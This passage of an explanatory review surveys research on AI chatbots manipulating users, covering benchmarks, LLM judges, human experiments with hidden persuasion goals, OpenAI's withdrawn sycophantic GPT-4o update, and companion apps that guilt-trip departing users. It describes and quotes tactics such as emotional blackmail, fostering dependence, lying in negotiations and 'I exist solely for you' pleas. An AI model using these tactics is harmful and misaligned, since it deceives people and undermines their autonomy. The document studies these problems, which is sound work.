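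It is also unclear how much of the subtle behaviour is manipulation. When the researchers told DeepSeek V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for obfuscation, feigned neutrality, blaming the user's outlook and pretending to share the user's goals all rose. They acknowledge that the increase may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful influence. If so, the scores for some of the benchmark's most common tactics may include careful hedging. Scores for feigned neutrality were also higher when the simulated user was more resistant (a correlation of 0.34), which would be odd if feigning neutrality were an effective way to manipulate people.

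### Benign and malicious instructions

The same experiment included prompts that told the model to push a particular option, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent. It covered DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4, with 4,000 extra conversations in all. The table shows how DeepSeek's average scores changed from the standard run.

| Tactic | Malicious prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | +0.70 | −1.41 |
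| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faked authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Pretending to concede | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The malicious prompt made DeepSeek more emotionally controlling, and the benign one made it less so, by a larger margin. DeepSeek used fabrication, faked authority and false concessions less often under both prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's spontaneous manipulation deserves more attention. But the standard run already gave the model a hidden target, so it is a poor measure of spontaneous behaviour. GPT-5.4 changed some of its tactics, but the simulated user's resistance stayed almost the same under either prompt.

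HumaneBench tested more models against malicious instructions. Building Humane Technology, a Silicon Valley group, wrote 800 prompts about everyday situations such as relationship stress, unhealthy attachment or a student planning to stay up all night before an exam. It gave the prompts to 15 models under three conditions: with no special instructions, with instructions to put the user's well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. The group scored answers from −1 to 1 on eight principles.

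According to the news site ForkLog, the benign instructions improved scores by an average of 16%, while the malicious ones turned 10 of the 15 models from helpful to harmful. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that only four kept their safeguards under pressure. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) says that most of the chatbots behaved safely by default.

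These results show that a company can often make a chatbot work against its users with a few lines of text. They are weaker evidence of how the models behave when nobody asks them to cause harm. Obeying a malicious operator and manipulating users without being told to are different faults, and a developer might fix one without the other.

### Judges that disagree with people

CogManip had 14 trained annotators score 1,680 conversations by six of the models. They worked in pairs, and both members of a pair scored the same conversations independently. Their raw totals differed greatly from those of the judge, GPT-4o, which gave mostly 20 to 40 points, while some annotators used a range from 0 to 120. CogManip therefore put each annotator's scores on a common scale before comparing them with the judge's.

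After this adjustment, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones was 0.459, which means the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in the human scores (0.459 squared is 0.21). That may be enough to find large differences between groups of models, but it is too little to trust the verdict on a single conversation. The researchers cite the extremely low probability of seeing such a strong correlation by chance as strong support for the judge's reliability, but it shows only that the scores are related. GPT-4's ratings in Li and colleagues' gaslighting study agreed better with people's, at 0.61 to 0.81.

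The judge's instructions probably also raised the totals. Under them, one extra sentence of empathy can count as manipulation, and the judge should find as many tactics as possible and not give a 0 "lightly". These instructions help catch subtle cases but will also produce false alarms. Since the same judge scored all 13 models, the rankings are more trustworthy than the scores.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked their judge an easier question, whether one described behaviour was present. The majority verdict of outside experts matched the judge's in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But the experts often disagreed with one another. On four criteria adapted from HumaneBench, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44.4% and 73.3% of the time. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models under test and finished second, behind another GPT-5.6 model. A judge from a different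 company would make that ranking more convincing.

Models may also be worst at recognizing the harms that matter most here, which are harms to autonomy, such as deceptive or coercive persuasion. In *DarkPatterns-LLM*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2025) asked six older models to identify the harm in 401 harmful replies. On average, the models recognized 84.3% of physical harms but only 71.4% of harms to autonomy. The test didn't measure how often the models manipulate people, but it did measure a skill that a judge needs.

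### How far simulated users resemble people

CogManip also measures the simulated user's resistance, from 0 for complete surrender to 1 for full independence. Averaging the results for each model in each of the five areas gave 65 data points, across which total manipulation and resistance had a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most strongly linked to lower resistance. Fabrication, faked authority and false concessions were rare, but each extra point for these tactics was associated with a drop in resistance of more than 0.1.

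These figures do not measure the effects of manipulation on people. GPT-4o is instructed to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the assistant targets one of its weaknesses. The same judge rates manipulation and resistance together, so judging a conversation manipulative may in itself lower the resistance score. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced real people.

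The order of the tactics raises a similar problem. Obfuscation and agreeing with the user's mistakes were most common early in the conversations, fabrication and faked authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail towards the end. The researchers describe this as a staged strategy of defining the issue, shaping what the user believes and then applying emotional pressure. This may be right, but the simulated user writes half of the conversation, so a person who became angry or left after the second message would produce a different sequence.

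Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked their simulated users more carefully. They compared six models for the role and chose Claude Sonnet 5, which experts rated the most realistic. In a sample of 86 conversations, experts then judged 81.4% somewhat or very realistic and judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9%. The researchers had designed the users to provoke failures, so the 53.1% average is not an estimate for everyday use.

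In one of these conversations, a user who felt unheard by their sister asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than she did. The model first explained how its answers differ from human understanding. When the user pressed, it offered "100% focus" and called itself a cleaner outlet than "a flawed human conversation". A tester who read only the first answer would have recorded good behaviour.

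Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that existing simulated users can copy human style, but that AI agents fail at different rates and in different ways with them than with real users. Their own method, which bases simulated users on records of real sessions, reproduced the real failures more closely. They studied task completion and did not test for manipulation. Still, if simulated users are unreliable for predicting ordinary failures, testers have little reason to assume that these simulations respond to guilt or flattery as people do.

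### Tests of dark patterns in single answers

Other benchmarks have no simulated user and score a single answer to each prompt. They are cheaper to run, but they can't detect anything that builds up over a conversation. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) based *DarkBench* on *dark patterns*, a term from web design for features that steer people against their own intentions, often for profit. They wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke such behaviour and gave them to 14 models, the newest from 2024. Three language models judged the answers.

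| Category | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning when asked to summarize or rephrase it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Giving harmful content, such as advice for crimes | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
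| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Not everything in the table is manipulation in the sense used by El-Sayed and colleagues. A clumsy summary can change a text's meaning by accident, and a friendly reply to a user who asks for friendship need not weaken anyone's reasoning. The judges were also not entirely neutral, as the one from Google's Gemini family rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two did.

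*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and applies it to nearly 40 models. It adds categories for exploiting a user's lack of knowledge and for evading difficult questions. For reasoning models, it also scores misleading logic in the written reasoning and reasoning that makes an answer look more trustworthy than it is. These two problems each appeared in about 27% of cases.

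The average rate for the main categories was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. User retention was again very common, at 72.4% and 75.2%, while anthropomorphization fell to 4.2% and 2.1%. In English, Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on had the lowest overall rate, at 11.7%, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 43.6%. Bigger models were not consistently better or worse. Averaged over both languages, the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had rates of 40.0%, 36.8% and 40.4%.

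The lower average is not evidence that models have improved since DarkBench. Llama 3 70B's rate was 61% in DarkBench and about 30% in English in the second study. Its published weights do not change, so the difference probably comes from the new prompts, categories and judges.

### Harmful answers and manipulation in the same models

DarkBench and DarkBench+ score harmful answers alongside other behaviour, so they offer a rough check on whether models that refuse dangerous requests also manipulate less. On harmful requests alone, Claude 3 Opus would have looked like the safest of the 14 models in DarkBench, with the lowest rate of harmful generation (15%), but its user-retention rate was 84%.

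Calculated from the published rates for all 14 models, harmful generation has a correlation of about 0.85 with sycophancy, 0.66 with anthropomorphization, 0.33 with user retention and −0.29 with sneaking. A model that gave fewer harmful answers was therefore likely to be less sycophantic, but not much less likely to cultivate a friendship with the user. Models from the same company tend to score alike, so even the strong correlations may reflect differences between a few companies' training methods.

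In the English results of DarkBench+, the correlation between harmful generation and user retention is about 0.48. It falls to about 0.26 without the four entries for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had low rates of both and appear twice each, with and without reasoning. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 Turbo (the 32k version) had a lower harmful-generation rate than GPT-4o (14.1% versus about 35%) but a much higher user-retention rate (81.8% versus about 36%).

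These figures cannot replace a proper comparison. Liu, Jing and colleagues left out responses in which a model refused on safety grounds, so their rate of harmful generation differs from an attack success rate. A model that refused 90 of 100 dangerous requests and answered the other ten harmfully would have an attack success rate of 10%, but could score 100% under this rule. The models are also at least a year old. A better study would count the refusals and test current models in long conversations without a hidden objective.

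### Rankings that change with the task

A single manipulation score for each model is useful only if a model that manipulates in one setting tends to do so in others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, ICML workshop, 2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper defines manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision. It scores the behaviour with fixed rules, so the results do not depend on an LLM judge.

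The 13,590 scenarios came from varying three things in each of six environments: bargaining, debate, a village, sales, a committee and sorting an inbox. The instructions ranged from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission, the reward for success ranged from none to high, and manipulation ranged from unnecessary to decisive for the task.

They then ranked the models in each of the first five environments by how often each model manipulated when it had permission. The average correlation between rankings across the ten pairs of environments was 0.055, which is almost no agreement. Four pairs had negative correlations, including debate and sales at −0.54, where the model that manipulated most in debate manipulated least in sales.

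When a benchmark combines its results into a single score, the tester's choice of scenarios can determine which model looks safer. In a hypothetical example, model A manipulates in 60% of debates and 10% of sales conversations, and model B in 20% and 40%. If the test is half debates and half sales conversations, A scores 35% and B scores 30%, so B looks safer. If it is one fifth debates and four fifths sales conversations, A scores 20% and B scores 36%, so A looks safer.

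Although there are 13,590 scenarios in total, each correlation compares only six models, which makes the finding less certain. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of the ten came close. A strong general tendency would have produced mostly high correlations, so the data are good evidence against one, but they cannot rule out a moderate tendency.

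ImpactBench's results suggest more agreement between benchmarks. It combines 26 benchmarks, some adapted from earlier work and some newly submitted by experts. Its researchers compared the ranking of the ten models on each benchmark with their combined ranking on the others. The median correlation was 0.73 for helpful behaviour and 0.80 for avoiding harmful behaviour. These figures are higher than direct comparisons between two benchmarks would give, because combining benchmarks averages out some of the noise. But if every pair of benchmarks agreed equally well, a correlation of 0.73 would still imply one of about 0.55 between any two.

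The two studies measured different things. Zaman and colleagues gave models permission to manipulate and placed them in very different situations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues included many harms besides manipulation. They also used the same simulated user, judge and style of conversation for all of them, which would make rankings more alike. A model's general care for users may therefore be fairly consistent across advice conversations but still be a poor predictor of whether it will lie in a negotiation.

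Zaman and colleagues also found that the cause of manipulation varies with the task. Task difficulty mattered most when models could gain by misstating a fact, as in sales, where a model might claim that a car driven 150,000 kilometres has done only 90,000. Instructions and binding rewards mattered most when models could gain by misrepresenting what they were about to do, as in bargaining. The researchers recorded three predictions before running the inbox test, and all three held.

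In bargaining, an explicit ban eliminated lying in all six models. Under milder instructions to act in everyone's interest, Gemini 3.1 Pro still lied 39% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B lied only 3% of the time under selfish instructions, but 39% of the time when the instructions permitted manipulation. A benchmark with only one of these prompts could therefore make the same model look almost always honest or frequently dishonest, depending on which one it used.

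## Experiments that measure influence on real people

Researchers have to test a chatbot with people instead of simulated users to learn whether it changes what people believe or do. In four recent experiments, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and measured participants' beliefs or choices before and after a single conversation, while a fifth experiment ran for eight weeks.

### Nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro

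Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of these experiments, with 10,101 people across nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated their view again.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In two of them, the person talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges while Gemini pursued a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one of these conditions, the prompt told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, the prompt suggested no tactics and told Gemini not to invent facts or deceive anyone. People in the third condition read cards with short written arguments.

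The cards were also one-sided. In the finance task, for example, they gave three reasons to buy one fund and three to avoid the other. The study therefore compares one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, and has no group that received balanced advice.

After the second rating, participants could act on their view, first without spending anything and then with money.

| Subject | Choice | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
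|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy, such as live facial recognition by police | Sign a petition | Donate some of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Divide an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Ask to consult a financial adviser | Stake an extra £1 on the chosen division |
| Health | Prefer one of two supplements | Ask to consult a health adviser | Give up some of the bonus for a trial of the supplement |

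The amounts are for the UK. The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end, so they believed they were giving up real money.

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change according to where a person started. Someone who initially disagreed with the model's or the cards' position counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who started out neutral or in favour counted as changed if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

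### Large effects in finance, small ones in health

The paper reports results as odds ratios. If a share $p_1$ of people change sides after talking with the model and a share $p_0$ after reading the cards, then

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means that the model and the cards worked equally well. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking with the model instructed to manipulate, and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87. Among card readers, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 3.44, although the share of people who changed sides was less than twice as high with the model (65%) as with the cards (35%).

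Each cell below gives the odds ratio for the model told to manipulate, followed by the odds ratio for the model given only a goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Commitment without money | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
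| Commitment with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Both versions of Gemini changed beliefs about policy and finance significantly more than the cards did. They had less effect on what people did. About 15% of participants donated to a campaign group after talking with either version, compared with 12% of card readers, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest effect on spending was in finance, where 62% of people staked their extra money after talking with the model told to manipulate, 60% after talking with the model given only the goal, and 52% after reading the cards.

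In health, the goal-only model did worse than the cards. It strengthened the preference of 50% of the people who already leaned its way or were neutral, while the cards did so for 58%. The health cards were much more effective than the finance cards, which strengthened the views of only 17%. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

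The model also seems to have been less convincing on health. Participants rated the goal-only version's helpfulness at 2.71 out of 5 in health, against 3.90 in finance and 4.25 in policy. They also found it more repetitive in health. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. A low odds ratio can result from a weak model or from strong cards in the comparison group, so the table doesn't rank the three subjects by how dangerous a manipulative chatbot would be in each.

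Responses also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US samples differed from each other in only five of 12. Indian participants were more willing to make commitments about health and policy, even though their beliefs strengthened less. But these comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they do not show whether Gemini's advantage over the cards varied by country.

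### More manipulative tactics with similar results

An LLM judge looked for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the goal-only model. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and attacks on an out-group.

Although one version used these cues more than three times as often as the other, the two had nearly the same effect on people. They strengthened the views of 56% and 55% of participants who were neutral or already agreed, and persuaded 14.7% and 14.6% to donate. None of the four outcomes in the policy studies differed significantly between the two versions. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model can use such cues more often (propensity) without influencing people more (efficacy).

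The other subjects complicate that finding. In health, 55% of people changed sides after talking with the model told to manipulate, compared with 41% for the goal-only model. In finance, the model told to manipulate strengthened more views (49%) than the goal-only model (42%). Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in these conversations because they had validated the judge only on policy. More frequent manipulation may have caused the differences, or the ban on deception may have made the goal-only model less effective. The evidence therefore supports their claim that propensity does not *consistently* predict efficacy, but it doesn't show that manipulative tactics are useless.

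The researchers also compared individual policy conversations. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No cue was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating. Appeals to guilt may put people off, but the model may also have used them when someone was already resisting, and correlations cannot separate these explanations.

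Cutting manipulative cues from 30% of replies to 9% would have reduced the process harm, but the policy results suggest it might not have made the model any less influential. User ratings would not have helped a developer notice this problem either, since participants in the policy studies rated the two versions almost identically for helpfulness, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5.

The 8.8% figure also doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people without being asked, because the goal-only model still had a secret instruction to win people over, which ordinary chatbots should not have. The paper comes closest to an unprompted rate in conversations where Gemini was supposed to help simulated users reach their own decision. The judge found cues in 1.9% of those replies. But simulated users are a poor guide to the absolute rate. With them, the rates for the two persuasive versions were 64.5%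 and 22.3%, more than twice as high as with real people.

### A hidden goal with and without a list of tactics

An earlier, smaller experiment also found that explicit instructions about tactics added little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some chose between products such as fitness trackers, and others chose how to handle emotional problems such as a conflict with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might have a low initial price but a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget.

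Participants rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o tried to help, another had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. In the table, the first number is the percentage of decisions that shifted to a harmful option, and the second is the percentage that shifted to the best one.

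| Version of GPT-4o | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 / 31.7 | 12.8 / 28.2 |
| Hidden goal | 61.4 / 5.3 | 42.3 / 11.7 |
| Hidden goal and list of strategies | 59.6 / 4.4 | 41.5 / 13.0 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful shifts in purchases, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden goal, but the conclusion is the same. Because the study compares two chatbots, the effect cannot come merely from talking to a chatbot instead of reading. The neutral group also provides a measure of how much people's choices moved without deliberate steering. The hidden goal increased harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points, roughly half of the 61.4% reported for purchases.

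Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o more than a bare hidden objective, so their conclusion that a hidden objective alone is enough to influence people is overstated. The prompt awarded 100 points for getting the user to choose the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The model also had the user's personality scores and was supposed to consider the weaknesses they implied before choosing a strategy. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could influence people without a list of tactics, but a plain instruction to promote a product might have had less effect.

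The apparent tie between the two manipulative versions is also imprecise, because a study with about 39 people in each group could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points. The list of strategies seemed to make the manipulative model easier to detect. In the purchase task, 28.9% of participants who talked with the version given the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked with the version given only the hidden goal. In the emotional task, fewer than 10% noticed such signs in either version. Most people in both tasks still described the manipulative models as helpful.

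### Detectors that do not track belief change

Shen and colleagues tested whether a program that detects manipulation in a transcript can also predict which conversations changed someone's mind, as it might if manipulation were reliably persuasive. They used PUPPET, a dataset of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and the UK.

Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. Those who chose investing rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. GPT-4o had a harmful hidden goal, a prosocial one or none, in each case with or without a profile of the participant. Its prompts for both kinds of hidden goal included manipulative tactics. After five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, participants rated the statement again.

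Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score every conversation using the prompts from four existing detection methods, which produced nine scores. They compared each score with how far people's beliefs had moved in either direction. Eight of the nine had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, which is effectively zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in belief change.

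These results do not prove that the detectors fail to recognize manipulation. A model can try to shame someone and have no effect, and a detector that flags the attempt is still correct. Shen and colleagues make the same point, describing such detectors as classifiers of language, not predictors of behaviour. A detector's score can't replace a measurement of influence, but developers have to compare the detector with human judgements to find out whether it recognizes manipulation.

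The judge used by Akbulut and colleagues did well on clear-cut examples and badly on borderline ones. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had even less success in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was only 0.35 to 0.49, and a language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The researchers abandoned the classifier and instead had the chatbot record, before each reply, which tactic it planned to use. An outside tester would have no access to such a plan.

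Shen and colleagues also gave four language models the conversation, the statement and the person's starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating directly. The models did far better than the detectors, with correlations between predicted and actual changes of 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's profile made little consistent difference.

The errors were still large. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had a typical error (root mean square) of 20 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so always guessing the average change would have done only slightly worse. Some of the correlation may also come from the starting rating, because a person who begins at 20 has more room to move up than down. On average, GPT-4o underestimated the change by 1.3 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it by 2.1 and 2.8.

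### Separating manipulation from good arguments

Suppose a person's support for facial recognition rises from 40 to 70 after a conversation in which the model cites solved crimes and also exaggerates the danger of being attacked. Researchers can't tell from the final rating which part changed the person's mind. Asking the person may not help, since people often misjudge what influenced them.

Ordinary argument probably accounts for much of the change of opinion in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues. More than 91% of the goal-only model's replies contained none of the eight manipulation cues, yet 46% of the people who had disagreed with the model changed sides, compared with 31% of people who read cards. The model may have used subtler manipulation that the cues don't cover, or it may have argued well and answered people's objections.

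Smith and colleagues tested warnings that told people about manipulation as it happened. 488 people sought advice from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had a harmful hidden goal such as pushing someone towards risky financial decisions. After the third reply, about half saw warnings that named the model's tactics and the goal those tactics might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the hidden goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them.

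This suggests that much of the model's influence depended on people not knowing what it was trying to do. If they had been responding only to sound reasons, finding out should have mattered less. But it is sensible to trust advice less when the adviser has a hidden interest, and people may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones. The experiment had no group that saw warnings about an honest chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the drop was general distrust. It also had no group that used a neutral chatbot without warnings, so some of the 15.3 points might have occurred without manipulation.

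A cleaner experiment would keep the facts the same and vary only how the model uses them. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, has conditions of this kind. In one, the AI is told to inform people rather than persuade them, and in another, participants are warned that it will try to change their minds. Researchers could add a version that presents the same facts with false urgency or appeals to guilt. Any extra belief change in that version would be a direct estimate of manipulation's effect.

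### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in the single-session experiments had to talk about the topic on which the model was trying to influence them, whereas in ordinary use people talk about whatever they like. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 American voters who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

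For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

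Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could be due to chance.

One reason for the small effect was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Dividing the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who received the intended argument gives an estimate of the effect on those it reached:

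$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07.$$

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity doesn't fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Arguing more often or at greater length might have worked better, but the covert group already rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

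These results are a strong reason not to infer a chatbot's effect on an election from a single political conversation. They apply less well to personal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about savings or a quarrel has already raised the subject, as the participants in PUPPET did, so a model with a hidden commercial goal would not have to introduce it. Velez and colleagues also studied brief political arguments, and did not instruct the chatbot to exploit fear, guilt or loneliness.

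The study adds some evidence on how long influence lasts, which the single-session experiments did not measure. In a separate test before the eight weeks began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably improved participants' opinions of it by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 standard deviations.

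### What researchers may not do to participants

A direct test of serious harm would require trying to cause it. Akbulut and colleagues say this would be indefensible, so their participants risked only small bonuses on invented products. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and illegal activity. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices and excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions.

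These precautions make it hard to predict what would happen with higher stakes. People might resist more if their own savings were at risk, or a frightened person might resist less. Excluding people with health conditions also leaves out some of the people a manipulative chatbot could harm most. In the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to target gullible and dependent users, but those users were simulated. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve a test of whether the same replies would persuade a person recovering from addiction to relapse.

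Studying manipulation also requires deceiving participants for a time, since the influence is no longer covert if they know the model's goal. Researchers therefore reveal the deception afterwards, and Akbulut and colleagues made participants pass a quiz on the explanation. The deception can still have lasting effects. Smith and colleagues found that participants trusted AI assistants in general less by the end of their study, whether they had seen the warnings or learned of the manipulation only afterwards.

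## Manipulation in deployed products and in developers' own tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, far more than any experiment could reach.

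### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Some of this was ordinary sycophancy, but urging an angry person to act on impulse comes close to manipulation, because it uses the anger to bypass the person's judgement.

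The update had been through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no scores, but launched the update |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
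| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

A model that fails the safety evaluations cannot launch, so the update must have met OpenAI's standard for handling malicious users. None of the checks that could stop a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track general progress.

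Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and OpenAI overruled them because users in the A/B test had responded well. The test compared users of the new version with users of the old one, but it measured their approval, which flattery tends to raise.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to make the model more sycophantic. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the experiment in which Llama learned from simulated users' approval to encourage harmful behaviour, but the OpenAI case is weaker evidence about user feedback because several things changed at once. OpenAI also gives no sycophancy rate for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how much more sycophantic the update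 was.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early. These changes address the decision that went wrong, but they depend on someone noticing a problem before launch.

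### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

OpenAI did not intend its model to flatter people. Makers of companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, have a more direct reason to influence their users. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave.

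The researchers held 200 conversations on each app. GPT-4o played the user for four messages, and then the researchers sent a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of them checked each reply for emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

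The paper's headline figure of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast, and the average with Flourish is 31.2%. The abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.

About a third of the manipulative replies made the user feel that they were leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In 13%, the chatbot acted as if the user needed its permission to go, for example by describing itself grabbing the user by the arm.

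De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some companies actively exploit the moment of farewell. Their audit shows what the apps did, but not why. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a chatbot playing a possessive boyfriend there may try to keep a user from leaving because someone wrote the character that way. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can avoid the behaviour, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to serve as a control. The cause makes little difference to the user, and El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation doesn't require intent.

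In records from two chatbots and an earlier laboratory study, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye. If 12% of conversations on the five commercial apps include one, and 37.4% of those farewells receive a manipulative reply, about 4.5% of all conversations would contain such a reply. People who have longer conversations would encounter these replies more often, because farewells were much more common in long conversations.

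To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant received one of six replies and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages, average | Further time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
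| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

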